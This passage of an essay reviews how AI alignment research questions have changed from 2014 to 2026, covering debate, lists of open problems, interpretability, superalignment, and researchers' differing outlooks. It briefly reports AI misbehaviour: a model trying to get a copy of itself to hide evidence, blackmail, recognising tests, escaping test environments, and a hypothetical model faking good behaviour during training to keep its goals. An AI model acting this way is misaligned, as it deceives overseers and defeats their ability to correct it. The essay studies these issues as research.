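Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate, in which the prover divides the claim as before, but the second debater, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of picking one to attack. The prover then has to show that one of the estimates is wrong. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true. To beat this, the prover would need to know which range contains the factor. If the prover can't tell which claim is false either, hiding the flaw no longer helps. The estimates also imply that the expected number of false claims is one, so they do not support the conclusion that all 1,000 are true.

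The guarantee assumes that the judge is right about the smallest claims, that the estimator has computing power comparable to the prover's, and that training produces debaters that play well. The most restrictive assumption is stability, which means that an honest prover must have an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An argument that needs 1,000 steps all to be true is not stable, because a 0.1% doubt about each could leave the conclusion in serious doubt. A correct answer that rests only on such an argument could therefore lose the debate.

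This partly resolves the obfuscated-arguments problem, less than five years after Barnes and Christiano described it. It also raises a new question about which important claims have stable arguments. Nobody knows how often an argument that an AI system is safe would be stable.

### Did precise problems do better?

Researchers made somewhat more progress on problems with a clear test of success than on vague ones. They had a long list of properties they wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty, and one criterion turned out to imply many of them. The problem of obfuscated arguments came with an exact example that any solution had to handle. Thornley could prove theorems about the shutdown problem, while corrigibility in general still has no accepted definition.

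Making a problem precise was not enough to get it solved, though. The problem of logical counterfactuals is still open, even though it has a very clear example, in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and recommends defection, even though two copies must choose alike. An agent should take that into account, but it is unclear how if the other player runs the same method in a different programming language, or makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Researchers may also make a problem precise because they are already close to solving it, in which case precision would be more a sign of progress than a cause of it.

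Most questions on the 2014 list call for a definition, which makes them look more mathematical than they are. An AI system can search for a proof in Lean once someone has written down the theorem, but no one can yet write a Lean statement that specialists would accept as the whole problem of corrigibility. Recent AI successes in mathematics may therefore help most with problems that alignment theorists have already made precise.

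The results have had more influence on other theorists than on AI products. No developer is known to use logical induction to train or test its systems, though Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 partly because of a very favourable outside review of the logical induction work. Debate is closer to being used. In 2025 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, sketched how a developer might use it to argue that a system is safe.

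In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said its ideas had become foundational to how people discuss agency in AI. This is an insider's opinion, given to potential donors, and influence on discussion is weaker evidence of the team's success than a result that other researchers needed.

An early critic of *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed. He thought safety and capability had to develop together, and even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable. His objection has held up fairly well. Utility indifference assumes that designers can write down an agent's utility function, but developers train today's language models and cannot read a utility function off the result. Soares and Fallenstein had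 accepted the risk that early work might prove irrelevant, and thought making no preparations was riskier.

MIRI said it left because it lacked time, which is plausible given the numbers. Soares and Fallenstein wrote for readers who thought smarter-than-human AI was probably decades away. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for general AI was nine years. At a rate of 1.2% a year, researchers would resolve only about 10% of the remaining problems in that time, or one or two of the 13. The problems' difficulty matters too, because researchers could have resolved easier ones in time. Doubts about relevance probably explain less of the decision, since MIRI gave much the same verdict on the whole field, including the experimental work its critics preferred.

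## Do newer alignment lists ask new questions or repeat the old ones?

Alignment researchers have mostly added new questions to the old ones, much as Ginzburg did in physics. All five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* remain in some form, but 11 of the 13 headings in the latest general list, from July 2026, cover other topics. Only some of the new questions arose from answers to earlier ones.

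### The lists since 2016

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test worlds from DeepMind, kept at least four of the five problems and renamed reward hacking "reward gaming". It also added safe interruptibility, the problem of making sure people can stop an agent and override its actions at any time.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the 2016 list after five years. John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, two of its four authors, had also worked on the earlier list, so the changes are better evidence of how thinking had shifted than they would be if the lists shared no authors. The paper sorted the problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and external safety, which means using machine learning to reduce dangers in a system's surroundings, such as cyberattacks. Robustness and parts of alignment extended the themes of 2016. One new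 problem was that large models acquire abilities nobody planned. GPT-3 models learned arithmetic as they grew, without explicit training in it, so designers could no longer assume that they knew what their own systems could do.

Some later lists cover a single method. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) covers training models on people's judgements of their answers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) covers attempts to work out what happens inside a neural network. The UK AI Security Institute's 2025 alignment agenda was also narrow and gave a central place to scalable oversight, especially debate.

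Other lists try to cover everything. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) named 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions, each roughly big enough for a dissertation. They argued that language models raise many problems that earlier lists did not discuss. More than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). A second meeting in May 2026 led to an update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

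Stephen Casper helped write five of these lists: the 2023 list, the 2024 list, the interpretability list and both Singapore lists. The organizers of the 2025 meeting also drew on earlier lists, including the one by Anwar and colleagues. A question can therefore recur partly because the same people keep including it, so its appearance on five lists should not be counted as five independent judgements that it matters.

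### Matching the questions

The table matches questions by content. A question is persistent if later lists describe the same failure in much the same terms, and renamed if they describe it differently. As before, a successor question depends on an earlier answer. A question is "new because systems changed" if researchers had little reason to ask it about the systems of 2016.

| Question | First list | Later form | Status |
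|---|---|---|---|
| How can an agent avoid side effects? | 2016 | Unintended consequences (2021), side effects (2026) | Persistent |
| How can people supervise work that is costly to check? | 2016 | Scalable oversight (2023, 2024, 2026) | Persistent |
| How can designers prevent reward hacking? | 2016 | Reward gaming (2017), proxy gaming (2021) | Renamed |
| How can a system cope with distributional shift? | 2016 | Rare "Black Swan" events (2021), novel contexts (2026) | Renamed |
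| How can an agent explore safely? | 2016 | Confining agents so that mistakes stay contained (2026) | Renamed |
| Can people interrupt an agent? | 2017 | Interruptibility (2026) | Persistent |
| Can one reward model represent people who disagree? | 2023 | Balancing competing preferences (2026) | Successor |
| Can people trust AI systems that supervise other AI systems? | 2026 | None yet | Successor |
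| What unplanned abilities does a model have? | 2021 | Dangerous capability assessment (2025, 2026) | New because systems changed |
| How does a model learn from examples in its instructions? | 2024 | None found | New because systems changed |
| How can developers stop hidden instructions from hijacking a model? | 2023 | Agent hijacking (2026) | New because systems changed |
| How can anyone test a model that recognizes tests? | 2026 | None yet | New because systems changed |
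| How can researchers measure AI risk precisely? | 2025 | No heading of its own in 2026 | Dropped, or merged |

None of the 2016 problems has been dropped. Safe exploration has changed the most, because developers now worry less about a robot making mistakes as it learns to mop than about agents escaping their test environments.

The July 2026 list has 13 numbered topics under four main headings. Two of the topics are old by a strict standard, which requires a topic to cover one of the five problems in substantially the same form. Specification covers side effects and reward hacking, and verification covers behaviour in novel contexts.

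Turnover = (13 − 2) ÷ 13 = 85%

A looser rule also counts topics that adapt or follow from a 2016 problem. This adds system design, which includes confining agents, and two control topics, which cover monitoring agents as they run and checking AI supervisors.

Turnover = (13 − 5) ÷ 13 = 62%

The length of the new list explains much of both figures. If each of the five old problems had kept its own topic and the other eight topics were new, turnover would also be 62%, even though none of the old problems had been answered or discarded.

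The answer also depends on whether the comparison includes subheadings. Scalable oversight, one of the 2016 problems, reappears in the 2024 list as one of seven subheadings under a challenge about unreliable evaluations. None of the list's 18 challenges shares a title with a 2016 problem, so comparing only the main headings would wrongly suggest complete turnover.

The two Singapore lists make a better comparison, because largely the same group made both. Each has 13 topics, and seven titles are identical, so 46% of the titles changed in about a year. At most 15% of the topics are new in content, since only those on controlling highly capable systems and on infrastructure for agents might be new. The biggest change was in emphasis, with the 2026 list giving societal resilience its own main heading because growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention is not enough.

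### Problems that grew out of an answer

The 2023 list by Casper and colleagues is the best evidence that answers in alignment lead to new questions. Learning from human comparisons was a good answer to the narrow 2016 question of how to learn from a few careful judgements. The 2023 list then described 23 problems with that method. It classed 13 as tractable, meaning that better versions of the method could address them, and 10 as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would need a different method.

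Several of these problems are real successors, such as the choice of what feedback to collect. Suppose an evaluator always correctly values action A at 1. The evaluator values action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlooks its benefits in the other 60% and gives it 0. B's average score is 4, yet A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a system that learns only from which action wins will prefer A. Numerical scores would avoid this, but people find them harder to give consistently.

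Another successor question is whose judgement the system should learn, which hardly arose when designers wrote the reward themselves. In three studies the list cites, evaluators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Standard methods treat such disagreement as noise, so the system learns the majority's preference.

Other entries are problems from 2016 in a new setting, and most of those are on the fundamental side. They include reward hacking, poor performance under unfamiliar conditions, and people's inability to judge difficult work. In one study, evaluators missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. Human feedback did not solve this harder part of the supervision problem, so it still appears on later lists.

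*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey of AI agents, still includes scalable oversight alongside newer problems, such as designing an agent's memory to be useful while protecting people's data.

### Interpretability: answered or exchanged?

In December 2022 Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who later led a team at Google DeepMind, published 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. The field aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks by using the numbers inside them to work out what procedures they had learned. Nanda graded the problems by difficulty so that newcomers could find one to start on.

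One obstacle was that a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A likely explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In 2023 several groups tried to separate the combinations with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a sum:

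x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ, with most of the f's equal to zero

Here x is the layer's activity, each d is a direction that may correspond to a concept, and each f is how strongly that concept is present. Training balances reproducing x accurately against using few concepts at a time. Using more concepts makes the copy more accurate but harder to interpret.

In 2023 Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. The next year it extracted millions of features from a full-sized Claude model. This work partly answered the question of how to separate overlapping concepts, but it also raised the questions of whether the network itself uses these features as its units and how much of the network's activity they leave out. In their 2024 list, Anwar and colleagues had already noted that interpreting features is hard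 to scale and that evaluations often overestimate how reliable interpretability methods are.

In March 2025, two months after Nanda co-wrote the list with Sharkey and many others, his team reported disappointing results from a test of sparse autoencoders. A simple classifier trained on the layer's raw activity detected harmful intent in users' requests better than one that used the autoencoder's features, especially on unfamiliar requests. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders and moved towards methods that help with a specific task, while Anthropic kept using related techniques to trace the steps of a model's reasoning.

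The team had stopped asking how the network works and started asking whether a method beats a simple baseline, which is a narrower question and easier to answer. The test gave them a reason to switch, so this was more than a change of fashion. But the test is weaker evidence about the larger question, since a method could be poor at detecting harmful requests and still reveal something true about the network. Nobody had reverse-engineered a large language model, and how large networks work remains an open question for the field.

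The exchange may also have made interpretability more useful to the rest of alignment. Anthropic's researchers have studied models' internals to estimate how much a model's behaviour changes when it detects a possible test. Researchers had little reason to do this in 2022, because few models showed any sign of recognizing tests.

### Superalignment: a question with a deadline

Most lists have no deadlines, but in July 2023 OpenAI set a four-year deadline for solving alignment for superintelligent AI. It announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. According to the podcast AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the team would try to meet the deadline by first building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level, then using it to solve the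 remaining problems. Leike told 80,000 Hours he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

The team lasted about ten months. After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved it and moved its work to other groups. Leike complained publicly that the company had put products ahead of safety, and he soon joined Anthropic. His account suggests that the team ended more because of the company's priorities than because the question was difficult.

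The team did turn part of the problem into something researchers could measure. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, so the team studied a stand-in in which a weak model supervises a stronger one. It scored the result by the share of the performance gap recovered:

Gap recovered = (student's score − weak supervisor's score) ÷ (strong model's best score − weak supervisor's score)

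If the supervisor scores 60%, and the strong model scores 75% with the supervisor's flawed labels but could score 90% with correct ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap. In late 2023 the team reported that GPT-4, supervised by a model about as capable as GPT-2, could perform close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The comparison with people supervising a superhuman system is imperfect, because a weak model's mistakes may differ from theirs.

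The four years end in July 2027. A company that could not rely on GPT-6.1 Astra to stay within its authorized scope in September 2026 is unlikely to have solved the harder problem by then.

The intermediate goal looks closer. In January, Leike (2026) wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that an automated alignment researcher is "in sight". By his account, Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and could run standard experiments mostly on its own. In an informal poll, the managers of Anthropic's alignment teams said they would give up 10% to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. Those figures are high for an assistant but well below what a replacement for the researchers would be worth. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in August went further, but only on failures that people already knew how to measure.

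A comment under Leike's post raises a difficulty that more capable models would not remove. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. If copies of one model do most of the research, they may all make the same subtle error, with no independent group to catch it. Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent voters for the same reason, since a thousand voters who always vote the same way are no more reliable than one.

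Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, supports automating alignment research but thinks people must keep working on the hard problems themselves. The automated researcher has to be aligned too, which may require solving some of those problems first. People who have not worked on a problem will also find it hard to judge the machine's progress on it, and if companies are racing, there may be too little time to leave everything to the end.

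### Three explanations for persistent questions

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had already judged the field too slow, see the persistence of old questions as a sign of stagnation. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compared the field to alchemy, whose practitioners worked hard without understanding their materials. On this view, the questions keep returning because nobody has the theory to answer them.

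Leike writes that Anthropic's scalable oversight team spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers, made little progress, and does not really know why. This is some evidence of stagnation on one question, but not across the whole field, because researchers have greatly reduced several other failures.

Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, offers a different explanation. He thinks most current models are fairly well aligned, but that researchers have so far faced only the easy versions of the problems. People can still read what a model did and decide whether it was acceptable, but they cannot do this reliably once the work is too complex to follow. Good results today are therefore weak evidence that the methods will keep working.

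In early 2024 Hubinger gave a talk on three ways that training might produce a misaligned model, and estimated the chance that each would be catastrophic. In a November 2025 post, he described what had happened with these three possibilities since the talk.

| Possible cause | Estimate in early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Now 1–5%, as the evidence is reassuring |
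| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Seen, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long-term goals in the real world rewards seeking power | 20–25% | Hardly met yet |

The third is his main worry. A company might train a model to run a business for months, because such a model would be valuable. Training it to succeed would reward it for gathering money and influence. If the model acquired its own goals this way, it would have reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed them, and training could then no longer correct it.

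This kind of argument carries a risk. If researchers call every problem they solve the easy version, nothing they achieve can count as progress on the real one. Lakatos would have asked for predictions, and Hubinger does fairly well by that standard. He stated the three causes before the evidence came in and lowered one estimate when the evidence was encouraging. He also expected models to become better at hiding misbehaviour. The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence fits this, although OpenAI caught it.

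The view that systems keep changing also has support outside Anthropic. Anwar and colleagues, for example, called language models a paradigm shift. Stoljar's distinction between lasting topics and changing problems also fits some of the table. In 2016 the term "reward hacking" covered a boat circling in a lagoon, and today it covers agents that extract hidden source code, but solving the first problem did not require solving the second.

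Others, including Leike, think the problem now looks tractable. Leike bases this mainly on audits by other AI systems, on which Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025. According to Leike, fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail, to almost nothing. These improvements are evidence against stagnation, since the models also became more capable over those six months.

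The audits are reliable only if models behave the same way when tested as they do otherwise. Leike thinks that models' ability to recognize tests explained little of the improvement at Anthropic, partly because removing one set of training data made Claude Opus 4.5 both less aware of tests and less misaligned. But the 2026 Singapore Consensus reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found so much awareness of testing in Claude 4.6 that it did not consider its results reliable evidence of alignment. Leike's post also came before the breaches and scope failures of 2026, which happened partly in settings that an audit of conversations would not cover.

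Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news report from early 2026, describes two researchers who became much more optimistic. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can learn from repeated failures because progress is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Yudkowsky doubts there will be time for repeated attempts.

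Optimists and pessimists agree that the hardest part of scalable oversight, one of the 2016 problems, is still open. Leike and Hubinger both say that nobody has yet solved how to supervise systems more capable than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, but that much would break down once models were far beyond human ability. The two sides disagree about whether researchers can reach an answer in steps, with less capable systems helping to align the next ones.

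*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) takes a fourth position, stated in its title, that would make the question moot. It also asks whether alignment research draws resources away from other ways of reducing risk. If alignment were unsolvable, the persistence of its questions would not be evidence of slow work or changing systems, and a low resolution rate would be the best the field could achieve.

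Failures can also persist after researchers have found a remedy. The 2026 Singapore list notes that developers could probably have prevented some recent incidents with established methods of training, testing and monitoring. It therefore calls for research into why organizations don't use the safeguards they have. Greenblatt likewise thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that companies will make their systems safe enough without regulation. If they are right, reward hacking and side effects could stay on the lists for years after researchers know how to reduce them.
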